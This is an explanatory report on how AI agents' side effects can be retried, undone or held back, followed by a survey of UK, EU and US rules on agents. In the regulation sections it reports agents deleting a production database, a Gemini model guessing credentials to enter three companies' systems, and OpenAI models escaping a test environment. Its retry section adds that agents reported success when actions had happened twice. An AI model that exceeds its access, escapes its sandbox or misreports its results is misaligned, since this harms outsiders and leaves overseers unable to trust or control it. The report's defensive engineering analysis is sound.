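| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose reservation is later cancelled | A record of which actions depend on which, and control over when they become final |
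| Conflicting effects | Two agents separately change the same document, and the result depends on the order | Coordination by whoever controls the document |
| Phantom compensation | A company withdraws an order, but the supplier has already acted on it | Control over who sees the order before it is final |

The first three rows come from acting while a result is unknown. If the flight booking had timed out, booking again could have given the user two flights, and confirming the trip could have left them without a flight. Asking for a refund might have returned money that the airline never received. Calling off the trip without a refund could have left the user with an unwanted flight. Waiting would have avoided these mistakes but left the trip undecided.

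The list excludes planning mistakes, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, and Trofimov and Novikov haven't proved that their three broad groups (uncertainty, the structure of the task, and interaction with others) are complete. The list is mainly useful for showing what a harness would need to find out from a service.

### What MCP tools reveal about retries

MCP gives a harness little of this information. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that since the July 2026 revision, a harness can't resume a broken reply over the web and has to send the request again with a new ID. According to *Streamable HTTP*, the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation. But the specification only recommends that the server stop work "as soon as practical", and the server may already have finished.

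The retry needs a new ID, so the ID can't also serve as an idempotency key. The Model Context Protocol specification has no standard field for a key in a tool's definition. Programmers can add one as an ordinary input, but a harness then needs information on how each tool uses it. An optional extension lets a server return an identifier for a long job, which the harness can use to check on the result later. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the reply containing that identifier can also get lost.

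Trofimov and Novikov found that the MCP hints introduced earlier only partly address one of the eight anomalies, duplication. A hint can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but it doesn't provide a key or a way to look up what happened.

They also counted how many tools set the hints. On 27 July 2026, they contacted 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry and received tool lists from 4,838 of them, with 98,291 tools in total. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. These figures are high partly because one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set every hint on all of them. Among the other tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

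The hint about destructive changes applies only to tools that can change something. Only 12.9% of all tools could make changes and had that hint, and 3.1% of all tools were marked as potentially destructive. Trofimov and Novikov read the tool descriptions without running any tools, so they couldn't measure how many tools prevent duplicates internally. A harness that relies on the hints can't benefit from such protection because it can't detect it.

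### Which failures a better model can fix

Li's results suggest that a better model helps most when the agent can check what happened. For lost confirmations, misleading errors and half-finished batches, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. A better model could also compare both prices before booking a trip and report that a result is uncertain.

When a request was still in flight or arrived twice, the service's rules accounted for 81% of the explained variation and the model for only 8%. Better judgement still helps somewhat, as GPT-6 Astra's duplicate rate for in-flight requests was 25%, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. But without a key or a time limit, a careful model can only leave the action unresolved or ask for help, and somebody else has to find out what happened.

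Agents caused duplicates at similar rates in all four harnesses, between 26% and 30%. But when Li had the harness automatically resend failed requests, the share of runs with exactly the right result fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated actions before the model could check whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often when told that the harness would check before any retry, and its rate of duplicates from in-flight requests rose from 50% to 71%. A harness helps more by choosing one key for each action, saving it and using it for every retry.

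Only the service can enforce that key, limit how long a request can stay in flight or confirm that a request has permanently failed. Zhu, Chen and colleagues note that records kept by the harness can't replace these guarantees. The shop's payment company may accept keys while its mail service doesn't, so the agent could safely retry a charge but not an email. If the mail service also sets no time limit and can't confirm that a message has permanently failed, the agent should tell the employee that the customer may or may not have received the email.

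## Undoing side effects or holding them back

An agent can do the wrong thing, such as refunding the wrong customer, even when it receives a clear result for every action. Engineers can prepare for such mistakes by keeping a way to restore the earlier state, or by delaying an effect until someone has checked it.

### Why deleting text doesn't undo an action

Suppose the employee learns after the refund run that the customer had bought two items, so both charges were correct. The harness can delete everything in the context after the list of charges, and the model's next call will be the same as if the refund had never happened, but the customer will still have the €40 and the email.

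*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into epistemic state and world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context and the information it has gathered, which a harness can always roll back by truncating the context. The world state is everything the agent's actions have changed outside it, and only some of those changes can be undone. According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), early agents that only answered questions could easily abandon a bad approach by shortening the prompt. But shortening the prompt doesn't restore the disk after a coding agent has deleted a file or installed a package.

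Rolling back only the context can lead the model to issue a second refund, because it no longer has any evidence of the first. Restoring only the files leaves the context describing edits that no longer exist. To avoid this, *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the files and adds a note to the context that describes the restored state and what went wrong in earlier attempts.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions can be followed by another action that leads to an acceptable state, and irreversible actions include deleting the only copy of some data. "Read-only" would be a better name for the first class, because setting a price to 12 is also idempotent in the usual sense but does change the price.

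They conclude that a better model can't make it easier to reverse an action the agent has already taken. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it points engineers to the tools. A service can add a cancel function, and a developer can move irreversible steps to the end of a task.

Zhai and colleagues also tested what an agent should do when the user changes the request halfway through. One version of the agent went back to the earliest action that conflicted with the new request, reversed what it could from there and kept the earlier work. Another reversed everything it could and started again. A model graded the first version's results 3.07 out of 5 and the second's 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. The first version threw away an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for the second. All the tools were simulated, so no real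 airline or customer could refuse a reversal.

### Three conditions and five classes

For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, require three things:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand holds the earlier state in full.
2. The agent, with the access it already has, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

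A log of the shop's old prices meets the first condition. The second isn't met if the agent may read the log but not edit prices, and the third isn't met if a customer has already ordered at the wrong price.

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes. The examples here come from the shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Listing a customer's charges | Act freely |
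| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing an employee's access to an account | Ask each time |
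| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough | Emailing a customer | Never act without authorisation |

The classification of a sent email depends on the definition used. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because the recipient can't unread it.

They labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of these, 62.1% had no effect, 21.5% were irreversible (R4), and about one in six fell into the three classes in between. R4 tools made up 57% of those that change something. These percentages are based on the tools available, not on how often agents call them.

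The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. Sufi alone checked 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious. At the two ends of the scale, the ratings matched the labels for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. But only one of the 31 tools labelled restorable (R1) kept that label. This matters because R1 would let an agent change things without asking. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it.

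Waghmare and Sufi also converted the MCP hints into their classes. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 got a different class from the hints than from the draft labels. The hints were more cautious in 85 cases and less cautious in 33, including ten tools that their servers marked as read-only but the draft labels put in R4. The hints cannot express compensation, so they could never produce R2. Because the draft labels are themselves uncertain, these differences don't show that the hints are wrong.

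A single label per tool may also not be enough. When a program closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

### Restoring a file can erase someone else's work

Restoring the earlier state may erase changes other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

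| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

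The same thing happened in Git, the most widely used version-control program. The agent saved a version, and then a colleague saved another. Undoing the latest version removed the colleague's from the history and left the agent's in place.

In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have reported a perfect recovery.

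A conditional change avoids this. If the agent changed a price from 10 to 12, the recovery program can set it back to 10 only if it is still 12. In the database tests, this restored the agent's row while preserving later changes to other rows, and did nothing if somebody had changed the same row. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose problems, and the edits never happened at the same time. The tests therefore show how recovery can fail, but not how often it does.

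### Snapshots and sandboxes

The table compares six methods of recovery or delay across the four kinds of side effect.

| Method | Files | Messages | Payments | Records in other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Restores them | No help | No help | Only if the service keeps its own |
| Sandbox | Keeps changes in a copy | Can only block them | Can only block them | Can only block changes |
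| Dry run | Shows the change | Shows the text | Shows the amount and payee | Shows the change, if the service offers a preview |
| Holding changes until the end | Discards them if a check fails | Cancels them before release | Cancels them before release | Cancels them before release |
| Compensation | Reverses the edit | Sends a correction | Asks for a refund | Calls a reverse operation, if there is one |
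| Proposal | A set of edits to accept | A draft | A payment request | A list of changes |

Many agents have none of these. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that stay in service, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

A **snapshot** is a state that the harness saves before the agent acts. The agent then changes the original, and the harness restores the snapshot if something goes wrong. Copying everything each time is slow and usually unnecessary. When Dong and colleagues measured coding agents, an average step changed about 0.005% of the stored data and 12% of the memory of running programs.

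The DeltaBox system saves only the changes. It freezes the current files and records later edits in a new layer, so going back mostly means switching layers. Saving took about 11 milliseconds and restoring about 2, compared with roughly 1,070 and 425 for E2B, an existing sandbox. This speed helps when an agent tries many possible repairs and returns to the same starting point after each one.

The harness has to restore files and running programs together. If it restores only the files, a program may still hold text in memory that is no longer on the disk, and may later write it back.

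Version control is a lightweight form of snapshot, but it doesn't restore everything. In *Cordon*'s tests of failed runs (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Git's restore command typically left 73 differences from the earlier state, mostly because it ignores files nobody has added to version control. None of the 15 runs could continue properly afterwards. Resetting everything and deleting the extra files fixed 12 of them. The other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions.

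Snapshots can't undo changes on other companies' computers. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon harness that saves a file's old contents before each edit and can return to any earlier turn, but can't take back a web request or code it has already sent to another server. Planarian can undo some of the changes that snapshots miss. Its database tool saves the original rows in the same transaction that changes them, and a rollback writes them back. Managing this state added 1% to 3% to the time tasks took. However, someone has to write a reversing action for each operation, and no such action exists for an email.

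A sandbox prevents an agent's changes from reaching the real files, for example by having a cloud coding agent work on a copy. The main drawback is having to set up the copy with the programs and data the agent needs.

A sandbox can fail in two ways. If it has network access and a working password, the agent can still change live systems, as happened when PocketOS lost its database while an agent was working on a test copy. And as Chen and colleagues point out, a sandbox doesn't determine which results should leave it. A wrong tax rate does no harm inside the sandbox, but the user may copy it into the real program along with everything else.

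### Dry runs and changes held until the end

In a **dry run**, a tool shows a preview of what it would do without doing it. If an agent means to delete one order but leaves out the condition that selects it, the preview might list 20,000 orders. Waghmare and Sufi checked two previews of file edits, and both left the file unchanged.

A dry run takes one extra call and is possible only if someone has built a preview. The preview can also be incomplete. A service might list the order it would delete but not the email that the deletion triggers to the customer. And if a colleague adds an order between the preview and the real command, the command may delete more than the preview showed.

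Cordon applies the same idea to a whole task:

1. The harness intercepts each tool call and links it to the task.
2. Changes to files go into a private copy. The agent's later reads use this copy, so it can build on its own work, but nobody else can see it.
3. Emails, payments and other outward actions wait in an **outbox**, each with its destination, its content and an idempotency key.
4. At the end, a program checks all the changes and waiting actions together, and may ask a person to approve some of them.
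5. If everything passes, the harness copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

The combined check can find problems that don't show up in any single call. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, but it would have deleted more files than the limit allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions.

A waiting action has no result yet, so later steps that need the result can't use it. In the refund run, the log entry includes the refund number, `re_9`, which the payment company issues only after it has made the refund. In *Atomix* (2026), emails and bank transfers wait until the end, but actions with a known reversal, such as a refundable booking, run immediately, and the system reverses them if the task fails. The agent can then use the booking's real reference number, but cancelling the booking may cost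 money.

Chen and colleagues timed 45 tasks designed to include a risky action. The average time, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 seconds to 31.4 when the reviewer approved every request. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them, because the runs ended early. The success rate on two sets of ordinary tasks didn't fall.

Holding changes back works only for tools that go through the system. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, defines a file write as reversible if the harness sends it through a buffer that can discard it, and irreversible if it goes straight to the disk. Once the outbox releases an email, Cordon can only record that it was sent and leave any correction to someone else.

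### Compensation

When an action has to happen at once, the remaining option is to offset it later. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built this into a harness, so that the agent's model doesn't have to plan the recovery. RAC works from pairs of tools, such as `book_flight` and `cancel_flight`:

1. It records every tool call and result in a log.
2. If a call fails, it retries when the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative.
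3. If neither works, it goes back through the log and reverses the latest actions first, because later ones may depend on earlier ones.
4. For each action, it finds the paired tool and the details it needs, such as the booking reference.
5. It adds a summary to the context, so the model can decide what to do next.

The pairs can come from the developer or from an extra label on an MCP tool. If neither provides them, RAC asks a model to infer them.

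In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, while an ordinary agent failed all three, even when it was given instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to compare the models, but they show that RAC can leave bookings uncancelled.

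RAC also dangerously assumes that an action had no side effects if it finds no way to compensate for it. An email would then count as harmless because nobody can unsend it. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. A safer harness would list every action it can't compensate for, so the user can see them. Compensation can also fail, and *UndoBench* has a separate category for faults during a rollback.

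The opposite default is to refuse any action without a known way to undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Before each change, POLAR uses a handwritten list of reversals to look for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the change if the score is too low.

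Across six models and three types of business, the average task score improved in only 8 of 18 combinations. Four of the weaker models did better on airline tasks, but the score of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on shop tasks. The scores measure completed work and don't count prevented harm, so some of the blocked actions may have been mistakes. Still, an agent limited to reversible actions can't do much of a shop's ordinary work.

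### Proposals and approval

A pull request leaves the decision to a person, and rejecting one leaves little to undo because the shared code hasn't changed. But if the shop's system deploys every accepted change, a mistake the reviewer misses may reach customers within minutes.

Approval can also apply to a single tool call. In Metere's design, the harness records the agent's request, asks a person or a fixed policy for a decision, and carries out the action only if the answer is yes. It then records whether the action succeeded. The records share an identifier, so an investigator can distinguish a refund that was only approved from one that the payment company made.

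The approval has to apply to exactly what the person read. L3M does this for files of build commands by storing a **hash**, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. If the agent changes a single character, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses. For a refund, the harness could store a hash of the charge, the amount and the recipient.

The main drawback of requiring approval is the attention it takes. Metere argues that people who have to approve every irreversible call will start approving calls without reading them. Waghmare and Sufi applied one such policy to 1,209 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which involved an attack, and found that it would have required 1,904 approvals, about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. At that rate, an employee could handle the requests from three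 runs a day, but not from 500.

L3M tries to reduce the number of calls a person has to decide on. A second model reviews each risky call and may suggest a safer way to do the same job, such as a file search instead of a general command. The agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw the call or defend it. A person has to decide only if the two models still disagree. Eisenach and colleagues warn that the reviewer can be misled, for instance if the agent's explanation leaves out where a value came from.

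L3M also skips this review when a person has limited a tool's reach in advance. For example, an agent may send code to an approved server without asking, even though it can't take the code back. This saves people's attention, but an action L3M allows without review may be irreversible.

### Turning an action back into an output

Dry runs, outboxes and pull requests all replace an action with a description of it, like the function that returned a cup of coffee and a description of the charge. Somebody can read the description, compare it with the request or throw it away without affecting any customer.

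Changing the agent's tools is often enough to hold back a side effect. If the shop replaces `send_email` with a tool that saves drafts, the agent can still write all the emails, and the employee can delete any bad drafts and send the rest. Pressing "send" takes a few seconds for one email but much longer for 200.

The shop could handle its 200 double charges the same way. The agent would have tools for reading charges but none for refunding them, and would produce a list of proposed refunds. An employee could see at once that the total was €8,000, or that one customer appeared 30 times. Once the employee approved the list, an ordinary program would make the refunds, with a separate idempotency key for each.

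That program would also have to recheck each charge first, since the list may be out of date by then. And if the employee overlooks a wrong line, the refund goes out and the shop has to ask the customer for the money back.

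## How laws and regulators treat agents and their actions

If the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop loses the money. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund or makes a promise the shop can't keep, the customer may lose out, and somebody has to put it right. British regulators addressed this several times in 2026, mostly by applying rules that predate the technology. In the European Union and the United States, much of the recent argument has been about the companies that develop the models.

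### What regulators mean by an agent

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, published guidance on agents in March 2026. *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), an account of the guidance by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes agentic AI tools as achieving goals autonomously and acting across several services, whereas older AI tools "merely assist decisions". An agentic tool may break a goal into subtasks, look up current data and make payments.

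That description covers goals, autonomy and effects, but not the loop. A coding agent fits it easily. The read-only research agent is harder to classify, because it plans its own searches but produces a report that only helps somebody else decide.

The guidance itself, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), avoids this difficulty by not defining an agent. One example is a service that asks customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest deals. An agent could do this without changing anything, but the CMA still expects accurate results and a clear statement of how much of the market the agent searched, because customers will rely on the recommendation.

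The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. A company could therefore become subject to financial regulation by adding one tool to its product, without changing the model.

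Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the EU's AI Act "product legislation" built around ideas such as "placing on the market" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Act also requires providers of advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control.

| Rule or description | What brings a system within it | Read-only research agent | Coding agent |
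|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis Silkin's description | Pursuing goals and acting autonomously | Unclear | Yes |
| CMA guidance | A business uses it in dealing with customers | Yes, if customers receive its findings | If its changes affect customers, for example through a wrong price on a website |
| FCA's approach | Arranging loans, payments or investments for consumers | Probably not | Probably not, unless it can also move customers' money |
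| AI Act's duties for advanced models | The model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Both agents could run on the same model, so the last row can't distinguish them. The CMA's approach can tell them apart, but it depends on who receives the agent's work as well as on what the agent can change.

### When a business's agent makes a mistake

The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. If the shop's agent misleads a customer about the right to cancel an order, the shop can't avoid responsibility by blaming the AI company. The shop may have a claim against that company under their contract, but the customer doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

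A business that breaks consumer protection law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Although RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), another law firm's summary, points out that the guidance isn't legally binding, businesses must still follow the law it explains.

In its refunds example, the CMA advises businesses to design the agent around customers' statutory rights, such as those for faulty goods, and any more generous terms in their own contracts. If a shop allows 60 days for returns but its agent applies a 30-day limit, the agent will turn away every customer who writes in the second month. One employee might make the same mistake, but colleagues would probably handle some of the requests correctly. The CMA asks businesses to act especially quickly when an agent deals with large numbers of people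 or with vulnerable customers.

Its advice on preventing such mistakes is weaker. It recommends refining the agent's prompts or workflows, but a 60-day limit in the harness would be more reliable because it would block a refusal on day 45.

The guidance is also not entirely clear about how much checking is enough. In general, it calls for a "human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent's decisions are correct, but for refunds it calls only for somebody with appropriate experience to regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. A shop that handles 500 requests a day could review a sample each week. A person who had to approve all 500 might soon start approving them without reading them.

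### When the customer has the agent

A customer may also bring their own agent. Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) published a statement the same day. In this case, Meta supplies the agent and its customer gives the instructions.

The CMA expects a supplier to explain the agent's risks and limitations, including what may happen if the user gives it more access or autonomy. Users must be able to control the agent easily. The terms and conditions have to match the marketing and shouldn't contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. After several weeks of discussions with the CMA, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA is still examining how Muse works in practice.

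This doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken purchase. Suppose a user asks a personal agent for a label printer and it orders one that takes the wrong labels. A supplier that advertised the agent as safe to leave unsupervised would have trouble defending a contract clause that made the user liable for every error. That could change if the user had turned off purchase approval despite a clear warning. The merchant may have done nothing wrong, and a signed payment mandate could help prove it.

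The CMA encourages people to check an agent's permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and suggests some may want to start slowly. This is sensible, but users must then predict what a setting will allow. Somebody who lets an agent "manage my inbox" may not realise that this lets it promise a buyer a discount.

The CMA and the FCA coordinate their work on personal agents with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement the four regulators published on 30 October, explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents. Their joint letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026), which followed on 16 November, sets out what they expect of companies that bring these products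 to market.

A single failure could involve all four regulators. The law firm Ashurst imagines a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data inside a streaming service. Each would have authority over part of the case, and the regulators would have to agree on who acts first.

### Personal data and the record of a run

When Muse gave a stranger a seller's home address, the harm came from a message rather than a payment. Such disclosures fall mainly under data protection law. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, including some in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections or reached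 outside systems. It had not found anyone in breach.

On the same day, 8 October, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. In the 37-page document, the regulator sets out how it currently reads the law and asks companies how they deal with it in practice. The document isn't binding. But the answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

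Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence under six themes. Eight are about transparency, more than any other theme. Five are about accountability, including what a developer should tell the businesses that deploy its agent so they can work out who is the controller and who is a processor. In data protection law, a **controller** decides why and how to use personal data, and a **processor** handles the data on the controller's behalf.

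Those roles are easy to assign when a shop hires a company to store its customer list, but harder when an agent chooses during the run which services to contact. For example, the shop's agent might look up a customer's address with an outside search service. The shop chose the goal, but no employee chose that service or decided to send it the address.

The ICO also asks about logs that record the agent's identity with each action and reveal any later tampering, and about summaries, produced after a task, of what the agent did and whose data it used. These summaries should come from the harness or the services involved, because one written by the model could leave out the event an investigator is looking for. In Li's experiment on retries, agents usually reported success even when an action had happened twice.

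The ICO accepts that many of these problems need technical and organisational solutions as well as policy. A rule that makes the shop responsible for a disclosure is hard to enforce if nobody can establish which service received the data.

### Deletions and damage to strangers

Consumer law offers little help to a business that loses its own data. Four companies played a part when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. PocketOS was using the agent, Cursor supplied the code editor, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway's API deleted the disk immediately. Who should pay for such a loss would probably depend on the contracts between the companies, and each could point to another company's decision.

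Accountability for an agent's actions is divided among the companies that provide the model, those that build a system around it and those that deploy it. As agents interact and one error leads to another, it becomes harder to identify who was responsible. Ashurst calls this the "many hands" problem in its account of *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper the DRCF's four regulators published in March.

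Someone affected by an agent they don't use may have no contract with the people or companies behind it. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials, and it treated the systems as part of the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. The affected businesses had not chosen to use an agent, so they had no settings or terms to review.

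### The European argument over models in testing

These incidents started a dispute over whether the AI Act was sufficient. The European Commission said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. It told Soares that a provider's duties for an advanced model apply from the start of the model's large pre-training run until its retirement, which would include testing. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, has also been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

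Gori replied that the Act's central concepts depend on a product having been released. A model in testing may not be on the market, even if it has already reached another company's computers, so using the Office's powers then raises "complex interpretive questions". The disagreement is partly about which provisions matter. A duty to assess risk can apply before release, but it is less clear what it means to withdraw a model from a market it hasn't entered.

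Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks the political backing, staff and technical expertise to use them. An incident in May supports this concern. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software, but the company failed to submit the report that the Act required.

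Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that restricting a model is enough, because the provider can respond that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to specify what they can require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problem. This would limit the model's tools without changing the model.

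Compensation is a separate question. Gori explains that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Stolen goods are a simple example. When an agent leaves its sandbox, however, the manufacturer designed both the agent and the sandbox. Gori asks whether a company should only have to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether somebody should examine what it did to prevent it.

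### Developer liability in the United States

Members of the US Congress have proposed making it easier to hold AI developers liable. In October, Representative Lori Trahan announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months (Transformer, December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

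The draft seems well suited to the Gemini incident, where the developer was running the model and the affected companies were outsiders. It is harder to apply to the shop's agent. If the agent emails a customer a false promise, the customer is a third party to the developer, but the shop wrote the instructions and supplied the email tool. The British approach would hold the shop responsible to the customer. If the developer were liable too, a court might have to divide the loss between the shop and the developer.

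A good argument for making developers pay is that they know most about the model, and when they correct a fault, every business that uses the model benefits. A small shop, by contrast, can do little about a model's tendency to guess credentials.

But some mistakes are outside a developer's control. Li's experiment showed that some duplicate actions depend much more on a service's rules than on the model. If a mail service sends an email twice because it doesn't recognise repeated requests, a better model might not have helped. A liability rule would have to separate the model's contribution from those of the harness and the service, or the developer would be liable for faults in other companies' software.

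Two other proposals mainly cover models before release. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Transformer reports that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills and the SAFE AI Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

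An earlier draft from Senate negotiators would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and created a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three more recent proposals had become law.

### Is existing law enough?

Those who think existing law is enough focus on the act. Misleading a customer is unlawful whether the business uses an employee, a printed leaflet or an agent. CXM's *UK Regulator Reminds Businesses* quotes the CMA's view that what matters most is "effects on consumer decision-making, not the novelty of the technology". This approach also lets regulators act now and prevents companies from escaping a rule by arguing that their product isn't really an agent.

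Mark Neely, an adviser on AI governance in Sydney, argued in October that existing law covered most of the harms from agents, and that companies should name somebody to answer for each agent's actions. Neely (2026) qualified this later the same day in *AI agents*, after the ICO had announced that current methods of training models make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and that it was raising the problem with the government. Neely wrote that existing law applied to agents, but that whether it worked well enough at the speed of the technology was an open question.

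The opposing argument is that existing rules were written for other things and leave gaps when applied to agents. Product rules suit something a company has finished and sold, but an agent's behaviour also depends on tools its user adds later. Rules for models apply to the developer, who may never learn about those tools. Comparing an agent to an employee works for a business and its customers, but it doesn't help much when a model in a laboratory enters a stranger's computer.

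A March paper by British regulators concluded that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents. In April, the UK's DRCF wrote that the challenges of agentic AI were outpacing existing oversight and that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

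These positions are compatible, because a law can apply to an act without making it easy to prove who caused it. The case for relying on existing law is strongest where a business deals directly with the person harmed, as the shop does with its customer. It is weakest for strangers and for unreleased models, where the injured party may have to show which of several companies was at fault. New liability rules would be most useful in those cases, and they wouldn't need to change what the shop already owes its customers.

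### Rules about systems and rules about effects

New rules could depend on what a system is or on what it can change. A rule of the first kind that copied the scholarly loop definition of "agent" would cover the chatbot with a calculator but miss the share-trading program. A company could also avoid the rule by removing the loop from a system that still makes payments.

A rule based on effects would depend on which accounts, records and people a system's tools can reach. It would apply to the trading program as well as the refund agent, and it would still make sense if engineers stopped using language models. It would also give companies a reason to remove access that an agent doesn't need. If the shop replaced its refund tool with one that only drafted refunds, the shop could have lighter duties.

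An agent's effects are harder to predict than they look, though. A company that listed only the tools it meant its agent to use would have missed the danger to PocketOS's database. A company that assumed its test model could reach only the test would have made a similar mistake. A complete list would have to include everything the agent could do with any password it might find, and many coding agents could reach nearly everything on the network that way.

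A rule that covered only direct changes would also miss the deal-comparison service, which can mislead thousands of people without changing any records. The CMA also treats the decisions people make after reading an answer as effects.

Rules based on what a system is offer certainty, because a developer can find out before release whether a model meets a definition and plan its testing accordingly. But developers can't list the effects of tools that customers haven't connected yet, so their duties may have to depend on the model's abilities, even if the duties of businesses that deploy it depend on its tools.

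Rules could also be based on an agent's degree of autonomy. MLex reports that companies have asked British regulators for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. But those levels describe how closely people supervise an agent, not the effects of its actions, so even an agent that needs an employee's approval for every action can do something disastrous if the employee approves it.

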